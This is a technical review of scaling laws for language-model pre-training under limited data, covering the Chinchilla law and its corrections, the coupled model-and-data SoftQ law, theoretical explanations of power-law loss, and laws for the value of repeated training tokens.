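# Scaling Laws for Pre-training on Limited Data

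## Background: how loss depends on model size and training data

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts how a model's error falls as the model, its training data or the computing power used for training grows. Developers of large language models use these formulas to decide how big a model to build and how much text to train it on. The best-known scaling laws assume an unlimited supply of fresh text. Researchers who study limited data instead treat the supply as fixed and measure how much they can reduce error by training a larger model, making another pass over the same text or using a substitute for new text.

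### Tokens, parameters and loss

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a language model, and it uses most of the computation. The model learns from a very large body of unlabelled text, most commonly by predicting the next token (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, 2026). A token is the unit of text a model processes, usually a word or part of a word. The model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to give the actual next token a higher probability. A larger model is one with more parameters.

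Loss is a model's average prediction error. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, while one that guesses evenly among 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of 10.37. Loss depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so researchers who compare models with different vocabularies often convert it to bits per byte, the error per byte of raw text.

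The relevant loss is the loss on held-out text, which developers exclude from training. A model can lower its training loss by memorising the training text, but memorised details may not help, or may even harm, prediction on new text. This is called overfitting, and its usual sign is a training loss that keeps falling while the held-out loss levels off or rises.

Researchers use loss as a proxy for a model's capability because it changes smoothly with scale, even among models too small to do anything useful, and tends to track performance on tasks. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that their models with lower held-out loss also did better on standard question-answering tests.

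### The first scaling laws

To fit a scaling law, researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of data, measure each model's held-out loss, fit a curve to the results and extend it to sizes they have not tried. The curve is usually a power law, in which each doubling of model size or data cuts the error by the same percentage. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method is attractive because runs that use little compute can forecast the result of a much larger run before anyone starts it.

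Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that error followed a power law in training set size for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on subsets of the data, each about twice the size of the one before, searched for the best model size for each subset and scored every model on the same held-out data. With very little data, the models did no better than guessing (for image classifiers, below roughly 25 images per category). With enough data, the researchers expected error to stop falling at some irreducible level, though none of their real applications had reached it.

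Loss on language tasks fell much more slowly with added data than theory had suggested. Theory had put the exponent relating error to the amount of data at −0.5 or −1, but the measured exponents for language were between −0.06 and −0.09. At the value for word-level models, about −0.066, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 4.5 percent, and halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. Better architectures lowered the loss at every dataset size but did not make it fall faster as data increased.

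Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in each of model size, data and computation, as long as the other two were not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by about 0.95.

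"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also used its loss curves to recommend spending most additional computation on a bigger model. For ten times the computation, the model should grow about 5.5 times and the data only 1.8 times. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. If the advice had been right, the need for data would have grown so slowly that a shortage of text would have been a remote concern.

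### The Chinchilla law

It was not right. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They summarised the results in a formula now known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

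L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never wholly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too few tokens. These two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, at rates set by α and β.

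The formula can guide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data once it is combined with an estimate of training compute, which Kaplan and colleagues had supplied. When a model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N operations per token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. The total is about 6N operations per token, or C ≈ 6ND for a training run on D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a detailed count for six models and found that the two agreed within 10 percent.

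For a fixed compute budget C, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Minimising the loss L under that constraint gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At this optimum, one percent more parameters (N) would lower the loss as much as one percent more tokens (D). If α and β are about equal, the best N and D both grow roughly with the square root of C, and their ratio stays nearly constant.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of computation between model size and data in three ways. They took the lowest loss reached at each level of computation across all their training curves, looked for the best model size within each of nine fixed computing budgets, and fitted the formula above. All three methods showed that model size and data should grow at similar rates. The estimates from the training curves came to about 20 tokens per parameter, with 20 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion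 parameters, 205 billion for 10 billion, and 21 trillion for 1 trillion.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested whether a smaller model trained on more data would perform better for the same amount of compute. Its model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher, which is four times as large. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Chinchilla also had a lower loss on every text collection used to compare them. Although this is only one pair of large models, the difference is hard to dismiss.

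In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result and traced its large error to three details of method: how the original researchers counted the computation in the last layer, how long they took to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and their failure to tune the optimiser separately for each scale. With those corrected, the result agreed closely with Chinchilla.

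### The corrected constants

The 20-to-1 rule has held up better than the published formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the fitted constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the Chinchilla model itself. DeepMind had not released the data, so the team recovered 245 runs from a figure in DeepMind's paper, reading model size and computation from each dot's position and loss from its colour. They excluded five outliers and refitted the same formula to the rest.

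| Constant | Published fit | Corrected fit | Standard error of corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Implied tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 | |

Two mistakes caused the difference. The paper's main text rounds β to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The table gives the unrounded values, which were preserved in the paper's source files. More seriously, the fitting program averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, and stopped before it reached the best fit. The original team confirmed this. The same fault produced implausibly narrow error bars. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

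With the corrected constants, a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens should reach a loss of about 2.53. The floor contributes 1.82 of that, the limited model size 0.36 and the limited data 0.36. With only 2 billion tokens, the data term would rise to 0.83 and the model-size term would stay at 0.36, for a loss of 3.00. Most of the possible improvement would then come from training on more text.

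The rule of 20 is fairly robust. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that which counts were used did not meaningfully change the constants or the ratio. The best ratio is less certain far beyond the tested sizes. Besiroglu and colleagues could only place it between 4 and 40 for runs of 10^26 operations or more, over a hundred times Chinchilla's budget.

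Quite different curves can fit the same training runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for curves that fit four published sets of runs at least as well as the curve from the standard fitting procedure. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest amount of computation tested, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. A single set of constants is therefore a poor basis for forecasts far beyond the runs it was fitted to, even though it summarizes those runs decently.

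The Chinchilla law remains the common starting point, but training a large model on a small corpus is also one of the cases where it is weakest. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside were the runs with the least data for their model size, under 0.4 tokens per parameter. Including them changes B from about 2,085 to 12,530 and β from 0.37 to 0.45. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in two newer collections of runs. The formula is accurate in the middle of the range but errs by several percent where model size and data are most out of balance. They attribute this to adding the two terms, which makes the benefit of a larger model the same however much data there is. In their measurements, increasing both together helped more than the formula allows. They instead raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, which reduced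 the average error for models larger than those in the fit from 1.48 to 0.47 percent on one collection and from 0.83 to 0.39 percent on the other.

### Fresh tokens and repeated tokens

The Chinchilla law also rests on an assumption that the formula does not show: every training token is new to the model. Hoffmann and colleagues trained all the models in their analysis on less than one full pass over the corpus. They even used training loss in place of held-out loss, which is legitimate only while no text comes round twice, since a model cannot yet have memorised text that it has never processed. (The final Chinchilla model did repeat some text: it went through its Wikipedia portion 3.4 times.)

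Once text repeats, D no longer describes the data well enough, and three quantities are needed:

- U, the unique tokens: the number of distinct training tokens available, each counted once.
- R, the epochs: the number of passes over those tokens. R = 1 means no repetition, and R − 1 is the number of extra passes. Some papers, including that of Lovelace and colleagues, use R for the extra passes alone.
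- D, the training tokens: everything the model processes, repeats included. When the whole corpus repeats, D = U × R.

Training on a repeated token takes as much computation as training on a fresh one, so C ≈ 6ND still holds when D includes repeats. However, the data term in the Chinchilla law also treats repeated and fresh tokens alike. The law predicts the same loss for ten passes over 1 billion tokens as for one pass over 10 billion, because D is the same, although the second corpus contains ten times as much text to learn from.

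The best way to train a model depends on which resource is limited. If computation is the limit and text is plentiful, the 20-to-1 rule applies. If model size is the limit, perhaps because the finished model must be cheap to run, it is worth adding fresh text far beyond that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. If unique text is the limit and computation is left over, training is data-constrained. The developer can then increase N or R or change the training method, but cannot increase U. Neither the ratio nor the formula was fitted to this case.

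That case is becoming more common. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pre-training grows about fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the computation calls for about twice the text.

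## How a fixed dataset limits the gain from a larger model

With a fixed supply of text, training a larger model shrinks the model-size term of the Chinchilla law but leaves the data term unchanged. The loss therefore cannot drop below the sum of the data term and the law's irreducible loss. For 1 billion fresh tokens, the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a data term of 1.06 and an irreducible loss of 1.82, so the loss cannot drop below 2.88, however large the model.

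| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss due to limited model size | Total loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 | 0.80 | 3.68 | |
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.36 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| 10 billion | 0.1 | 0.16 | 3.04 | 0.20 |
| 100 billion | 0.01 | 0.07 | 2.95 | 0.09 |
| No limit | | 0 | 2.88 | 0.07 |

Each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the model-size term by 10^−0.3478, or 0.45, so it lowers the loss by a little under half as much as the previous increase did. A second billion tokens would lower the loss by 0.24, which is more than going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters would. If a model already has more than about 3.2 billion parameters, no further increase in size could lower the loss that much.

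The lower rows are probably too optimistic. They fall in the region of the five excluded outliers, whose losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other models trained with similar computation. In a single pass over very little text, a larger model can even do worse than a smaller one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models for one pass over 100 million tokens, and the loss rose from 4.87 at 72 million parameters to 5.30 at 1.4 billion. At their usual batch size, one pass is only about 380 parameter updates. When they allowed 16 or 32 passes and tuned the training settings, the loss instead fell with model size, from 3.62 for the smallest model to 3.34 for the largest. A fair measurement of the gain from a larger model on a small corpus therefore has to train each model for as long as it benefits.

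### Why the two terms should interact

The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that growing a corpus from one billion to two billion tokens lowers loss by 0.24, whether the model has 100 million parameters or 100 billion. Xu and colleagues explain why this is unlikely. A sufficiently small model cannot absorb everything in either corpus, so it should reach about the same loss on both. A very large model has capacity to spare, so its loss should reflect the full difference between the two corpora.

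Kaplan and colleagues had a formula with this property two years before the Chinchilla law:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/U]^α_D

The fitted values are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. The data variable is U, the number of unique tokens, because the team trained on fixed subsets of its corpus until held-out loss stopped falling. With unlimited data, the formula reduces to (N_c/N)^0.076, and with unlimited model size, it reduces to (D_c/U)^0.103. When both are finite, the outer exponent applies to the sum of the model and data terms, so the effect of changing one term depends on the size of the other.

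At 1 billion tokens, the formula gives losses of 2.96, 2.79, 2.75 and 2.75 for the four model sizes in the table. The corpus and the tokens differ from Chinchilla's, so only the differences in loss are comparable. The first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.16, the second by 0.04 and the third by less than 0.01. These gains shrink much faster than under the additive law. Doubling the data lowers the loss by 0.08 for the smallest model and by 0.19 for the largest.

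Kaplan and colleagues chose this form to meet three requirements. A change of vocabulary should rescale the loss by an overall factor. When only one resource is limited, the loss should follow the power law measured for that resource alone. The penalty for finite data should shrink in proportion to 1/U once U is large, as sampling variance does. They acknowledged that the third requirement had much weaker support, but it was their reason for rejecting a more symmetric formula, in which each term has its own exponent and a further fitted power applies to the sum. Videau and colleagues later found that essentially the same symmetric formula, with a floor added, fit better than the additive law.

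In the chosen formula, the relative penalty for finite data depends only on N^0.74/U. This leads to a rule for how much text a model needs if its loss is to stay within about 2 percent of what unlimited text would give, which is roughly the random variation between runs:

U ≳ 5,000 × N^0.74

A model eight times larger needs about five times as much text. Under this rule, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, and 1 billion tokens are enough for a model with only about 15 million parameters. A larger model can still reach a lower loss on the same billion tokens, but it gains less than it would with unlimited text.

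I'd not lean hard on the exact numbers in this rule.

The team trained every model with 10 percent dropout, which limits overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network, and did not tune the rate for different model or dataset sizes. The formula failed on the smallest dataset, of about 20 million tokens, where one pass took only 40 updates and overfitting began very early.

### Twenty combinations of model size and data

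Xu and colleagues measured the interaction with much more careful tuning. They trained models of five sizes (72, 140, 257 and 664 million parameters, and 1.4 billion) on each of four sets of web text, containing 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens. Each smaller set was part of the next larger one, and they evaluated all models on the same 10 million held-out tokens. For every pair of model size and dataset, they searched for the best number of passes over the data, learning rate and weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero). At 300 million tokens, they tried only the settings that had worked best at 200 and 400 million. Each result therefore approximates the best loss that a model of that size can reach when trained on that dataset.

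Reducing the data raised the loss more for larger models. According to the formula fitted to the 20 results, cutting the corpus from 400 million tokens to 100 million raises the loss by 0.26 for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest. An additive law fitted to the same runs gives an increase of 0.35 for both. A larger model therefore helps less when data is scarce. A twentyfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.44 with 400 million tokens but by only 0.26 with 100 million. The smallest model on the largest corpus and the largest model on the smallest corpus reach about the same loss, 3.34, so in this range four times the text helped about as much as twenty times the parameters.

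Lovelace and colleagues found a related interaction in separate runs without this tuning for each pair. Larger models overfitted faster on repeated text.

The formula from Xu and colleagues, called SoftQ, is:

L = E + [A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ)

With unlimited data, the loss above the floor E falls as N^−α. With unlimited model size, it falls as U^(−α/(1+α)), which is always slower. The constant ρ sets how sharply the loss shifts from one limit to the other. When ρ is very large, only the tighter limit affects the loss, and when ρ is small, both affect it over a wide range. SoftQ has five fitted constants, the same number as the Chinchilla law.

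The team compared SoftQ with three other laws: the Chinchilla law with U as its data variable, a law from Muennighoff and colleagues that discounts repeated tokens and surplus parameters, and the Quanta law, which is SoftQ with ρ fixed at 1. For the held-out test, the team fitted each law to the runs with 100 to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the loss of the five runs with 400 million. The team also refitted all four laws to an independent set of runs from Kim and colleagues. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the loss.

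| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 runs | Held-out runs | Runs from Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Chinchilla law's errors on the held-out runs follow the pattern expected from its additive form. Its prediction was 0.060 too low for the smallest model, which gained less from the extra text than the law predicts, and 0.014 too high for the largest. SoftQ was within 0.01 at every size. This is good evidence for coupling the two terms, though the held-out test is modest, with only five points and a third more data than the fit.

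### An infinitely large model against twice the data

Letting N grow without limit in the fitted SoftQ formula leaves a curve that depends only on the corpus:

L = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

U is in billions of tokens, so a corpus of 100 million tokens has U = 0.1 and a limiting loss of 3.30. The fitted formula also gives the loss for each model size if the corpus doubles to 200 million tokens.

| Model size | Loss with 100 million tokens | Gain from unlimited model size | Gain from doubling the tokens |
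|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 3.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 140 million | 3.49 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 257 million | 3.43 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 664 million | 3.36 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.34 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

For the smallest model, increasing the parameter count without limit helps more than adding another 100 million tokens of data. The two gains are about equal at 140 million parameters, or roughly 0.7 unique tokens per parameter. At 1.4 billion parameters, the extra tokens help about seven times as much as unlimited growth in model size.

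These comparisons stay close to the measured range and are fairly robust. Refitting without the five 400-million-token runs gives the same limit of 3.30 at 100 million tokens. The curve is unreliable far beyond that range. A floor of 0.306 would mean that an ideal model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 74 percent, which is hard to believe of web text. The floor drops to practically zero without those five runs, and rises to 2.436 when the formula is refitted to the runs from Kim and colleagues, which used text from the same source but a different training setup.

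A lower loss floor produces a smaller fitted exponent, because the power-law term has to cover more of the loss. SoftQ's data exponent is 0.125 on the first set of runs and 0.37 on the second. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a research blog post, criticizes early scaling laws on the same grounds, since their implicit floor of zero biased their exponents. The fitted curve is therefore useful for comparing options near 100 million tokens but is a poor guide to results at a trillion.

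### Why loss follows a power law in the data

The exponent on the data term determines how quickly the loss of an infinitely large model falls as the corpus grows. Theorists have offered several explanations for why this decline should follow a power law.

In the data-manifold account, a model represents each piece of text as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the points may lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions, d. If U training examples are scattered over that surface, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as U^(−1/d), because halving the spacing takes 2^d times as many points. If the error grows as the distance to the power c, the loss above the floor falls as U^(−c/d). The value of c depends on how smooth the true pattern is and how well the model interpolates. Language would have a small exponent c/d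 because its d is large.

Tests of this account have been inconclusive. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports estimates of d from the internal representations of six language models. The peak estimate was about 19 to 22 in every model, although the representations had 768 to 2,048 coordinates. This implies a data exponent near 0.1 if c = 2, close to the value Kaplan and colleagues measured, but 0.2 if c = 4. Nobody has measured c independently.

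*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) estimates the dimension d from a similar relation for model size, in which the exponent is 2/d. The older OpenAI exponent of 0.076 implies about 26 dimensions, and Chinchilla's exponent of about 0.34 implies 6. The paper attributes the estimate of 26 to undertrained models and treats 6 as the better estimate, though it is far from the measured 20. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports a test, using at most 800,000 tokens, on models that use only part of their parameters for each token. The smoothness inferred from varying the model did not quite match the smoothness inferred from varying the data. The geometry gives a plausible reason for a power law, but it does not yet determine the exponent.

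Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed instead that a model learns many separate skills, or quanta, starting with those it needs most often. The argument has three steps, which Xu and colleagues set out for a fixed corpus:

1. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α). A model that has learned the first n skills still errs on the rest, and their combined share is proportional to n^−α.
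2. If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α.
3. If learning a skill takes a minimum number of examples in the corpus, the rarest learnable skill is the one that just reaches that minimum. This makes n proportional to U^(1/(1+α)), so the loss above the floor falls as U^(−α/(1+α)).

A larger model stops helping because, although it has room for rarer skills, the corpus contains too few examples of them, and repeating the corpus adds no new examples. The two limits in steps 2 and 3 are built into SoftQ.

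However, the predicted data exponent tends to be too low. The corrected Chinchilla value of α, 0.348, implies a data exponent of 0.26, while the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps or data. It notes that the usual link between a skill's frequency and its learning time holds only for plain gradient descent, whereas developers normally train language models with adaptive methods such as Adam.

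Another objection is that the theory treats skills as independent and leaves out how they build on one another (*What do Language Models Learn and When?*, 2026). Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) also found power-law improvement on synthetic data with no explicit power law in it, such as random walks on graphs, as discussed in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026). A power law in skill frequency may therefore be sufficient for power-law improvement but not necessary.

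The two accounts are also compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) models data as disconnected clusters of varying size, each with its own internal geometry. The data exponent is the smaller of c/d and α/(1+α), because the slower improvement eventually dominates. In this model, a network learns many skills gradually and in parallel.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence for stepwise learning. It tracks the loss on individual held-out tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short interval and levelled off again, and the drop came at much the same point in runs with different random seeds. Many tokens had this drop early in training and progressively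 fewer had it later, roughly following a power law. Combining this distribution of learning times with one shared shape for the drop reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve, including across 50 runs that varied the amount of data from 1 to 35 billion tokens. The result supports the idea that a smooth curve can consist of many small steps. It does not establish that frequency determines their order, because the researchers measured the learning times from the runs rather than predicting them from the text.

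Cagnetta and colleagues did make a prediction from the text, using a third mechanism. A word's influence on later words weakens with distance, and in a small corpus the weakest influences are indistinguishable from chance. More text reveals longer-range patterns, which lets a model make use of more of the preceding context. They measured two quantities:

- The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^−b. Sampling noise in a corpus of U tokens is about U^(−1/2), so the longest detectable range grows as U^(1/(2b)).
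- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its limit as n^−g.

Substituting the first relation into the second shows that the loss above the floor falls as U^(−g/(2b)), if the model quickly learns to use the context within range. For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, g was 0.325 and b was 0.88, which predicts a data exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141 ± 0.025. Transformers trained on increasing amounts of each corpus improved at rates consistent with these predictions, with no constant adjusted to make them fit.

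This is a stricter test than matching a published exponent after the fact, but it is not fully independent. The team could not measure the uncertainty over long contexts by counting, so they estimated g from the losses of trained models. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that g is a property of the text. If so, a better architecture would lower the loss without changing how fast it falls with more data, as Hestness and colleagues observed in 2017. The models in these experiments made effective use of only a few tens of tokens of context, and it is not known whether the same mechanism governs models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

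## What repeated data is worth

A developer who has run out of new text can train on the old text again. To estimate how much the extra passes help, researchers usually convert the repeated tokens into a smaller amount of fresh text, called the effective data, and use that amount in place of D in the Chinchilla law. A repeated token has a value of 1 if it helps as much as a fresh one and 0 if it does not help at all.

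### The effective-data law

The best-known law of this kind comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The team trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, and some models made as many as 1,500 passes over their text. The team always repeated a whole dataset, reshuffling it after each pass, and drew each smaller dataset from the larger ones so that runs would differ in the amount of text and as little as possible in its content.

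The law follows from an assumption of exponential decay:

1. Suppose each pass uses up a fixed fraction δ of the value a token still has. If a fresh token is worth 1, its first repeat is worth 1 − δ, its second (1 − δ)^2, and so on.
2. Adding up R passes over U unique tokens gives a geometric series, with the sum D' = U + U × [(1 − δ)/δ] × [1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1)].
3. Write R* for (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*), and the sum becomes:

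D' = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

For a few passes, D' is close to D, so repeated text is nearly as good as new text. For very many passes, D' approaches U(1 + R*) and stops growing. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the law to 182 of their runs and found R* = 15.39, which means that each pass uses up about 6 percent of a token's remaining value. For a corpus of 1 billion unique tokens, the formula gives:

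| Passes | Tokens processed (billions) | Effective data (billions) | Average value of a repeated token | Value of a token in the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.6 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 40 | 15.2 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| No limit | | 16.4 | 0 | 0 |

With the team's constants for C4, the data term of the loss is 1.00 after one pass over 1 billion tokens, 0.63 after four passes and 0.43 after sixteen. More passes over the same tokens cannot bring it below 0.37. A single pass over 4 billion fresh tokens would bring it to 0.61, only slightly better than four passes over 1 billion.

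### The discount for surplus parameters

The same law discounts parameters, so that a larger model gains less on a small corpus than the Chinchilla law predicts. Muennighoff and colleagues gave model size a ceiling of the same form. They start from N_U, the compute-optimal model size for one pass over the corpus. In their fit N_U is 0.051 × U, or about one parameter per 20 tokens. Parameters beyond N_U lose value as they accumulate:

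N' = N_U + N_U·R_N*(1 − e^(−(N/N_U − 1)/R_N*))

The fitted R_N* is 5.31, so surplus parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens do. The team therefore advised using extra computation more for passes over the data than for parameters, though Lovelace and colleagues dispute this advice. For 1 billion unique tokens, N_U is 51 million, and no model can count for more than about 322 million parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters already counts for 314 million, so under this law making it infinitely large would lower the loss by only about 0.005.

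The two ceilings are hard to estimate separately. With no discount, the law explains 14 percent of the variation in loss across the 182 runs. Discounting only repeated tokens raises this to 74 percent but gives an R* of only 2.9. Discounting excess parameters as well raises it to 78 percent and gives the published R* of 15.39. The exact geometric series, without the approximation in step 3, explains 81 percent, with δ = 0.0104. That value implies that endless repetition could make a corpus worth about 96 times its size, compared with 16 times under the published formula.

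The two versions give similar values for four passes, 3.9 and 3.7 times the corpus, but for sixteen passes they give 14.8 and 10.6 times. The estimate for the first few passes is therefore reasonably solid, while the estimate of the most that repetition can be worth is close to a guess.

### The four-epoch rule

The paper's experiment was narrower than the common summary of its main finding, "four epochs are free". Developers had already trained models on repeated text. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model for science, was trained for 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens. But its developers trained no matching model on fresh text, so nobody could tell how much the repetition had reduced its performance.

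Muennighoff and colleagues compared unique and repeated data while holding computation fixed for each model size. They trained models of 2.8, 4.2 and 8.7 billion parameters on 55, 84 and 178 billion tokens respectively, about 20 tokens per parameter. For each size, they used eight datasets with different amounts of unique text. The largest had enough for the whole training run without repetition. The smallest had about a fortieth as much, so the model went through it 44 times.

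The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a validation loss 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. Four passes also barely changed scores on 19 language tasks. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, the 2.8-billion-parameter models averaged 20.9 after one pass, 20.6 after four, 19.2 after fourteen and 14.1 after forty-four. Models trained in the same configurations on OSCAR, a noisier web collection, showed the same trend.

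The rule compares two runs with the same model size, number of training tokens and amount of computation, but in one run repeats replace three quarters of the fresh text. The evidence comes from models with 2.8 to 8.7 billion parameters, trained on English web text with about 20 tokens per parameter. The abstract of the 2025 journal version includes the condition "for a fixed compute budget", but the slogan omits it.

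The rule is easy to misapply without its condition of a fixed computation budget. Three extra passes over a fixed corpus quadruple the computation, and four passes is not the best number when computation is plentiful. With 100 million unique tokens, the team got its lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as the one-pass optimum. This took about 7,000 times the computation and cut the loss by more than half. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) states the fixed budget correctly but places the start of diminishing returns after the fourth pass, whereas in the fitted law they begin with the second.

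Even under the original conditions, "free" is a slight overstatement. Loss changes slowly with data at this scale, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a lot of text. By the team's own constants, training the 8.7-billion-parameter model once on about 17 percent less text, all of it fresh, would have raised its loss by the same 0.5 percent. By that estimate, its repeated tokens were worth about three quarters as much as fresh ones. The law itself predicts an increase of about 0.7 percent, most of it from surplus parameters, because 8.7 billion is well above the law's optimum for 44 billion unique tokens.

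### Letting the ceiling vary

A single R* for every model and corpus is a strong assumption. It does not hold across training objectives. Diffusion language models, which learn to restore masked text, have a much larger R* (Ni et al., 2025, cited in Lovelace et al.). The assumption may not hold among models trained on ordinary next-token prediction either.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested the assumption on models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They used between 30 million and 30 billion unique tokens from Dolma-3, a large open training corpus, made up to 64 passes, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay. Their law gives the average value of a repeated token its own symbol, η:

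L = E + A/N^α + B/[U + η(D − U)]^β

η = [R*/(R − 1)] × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

This is the exponential law again, without the discount for surplus parameters. The new part is that R* depends on model size and on unique tokens per parameter:

R* = K·(U/N)^ρ·N^σ

For repetition, the fitted natural logarithm of K is 10.93. The exponent ρ is −0.42, with a 95 percent interval from −0.71 to −0.15, and σ is −0.41, with an interval from −0.55 to −0.35. (The team fitted separate constants for paraphrased text.) The point estimates give these ceilings:

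| Parameters | R* at 2 unique tokens per parameter | R* at 20 | R* at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 36 | 14 | 7.6 |
| 100 million | 22 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| 600 million | 10 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

A constant R* looks too simple, since letting it vary reduced the typical error on runs left out of the fit from about 2.8 percent of the loss to 2.0 percent.

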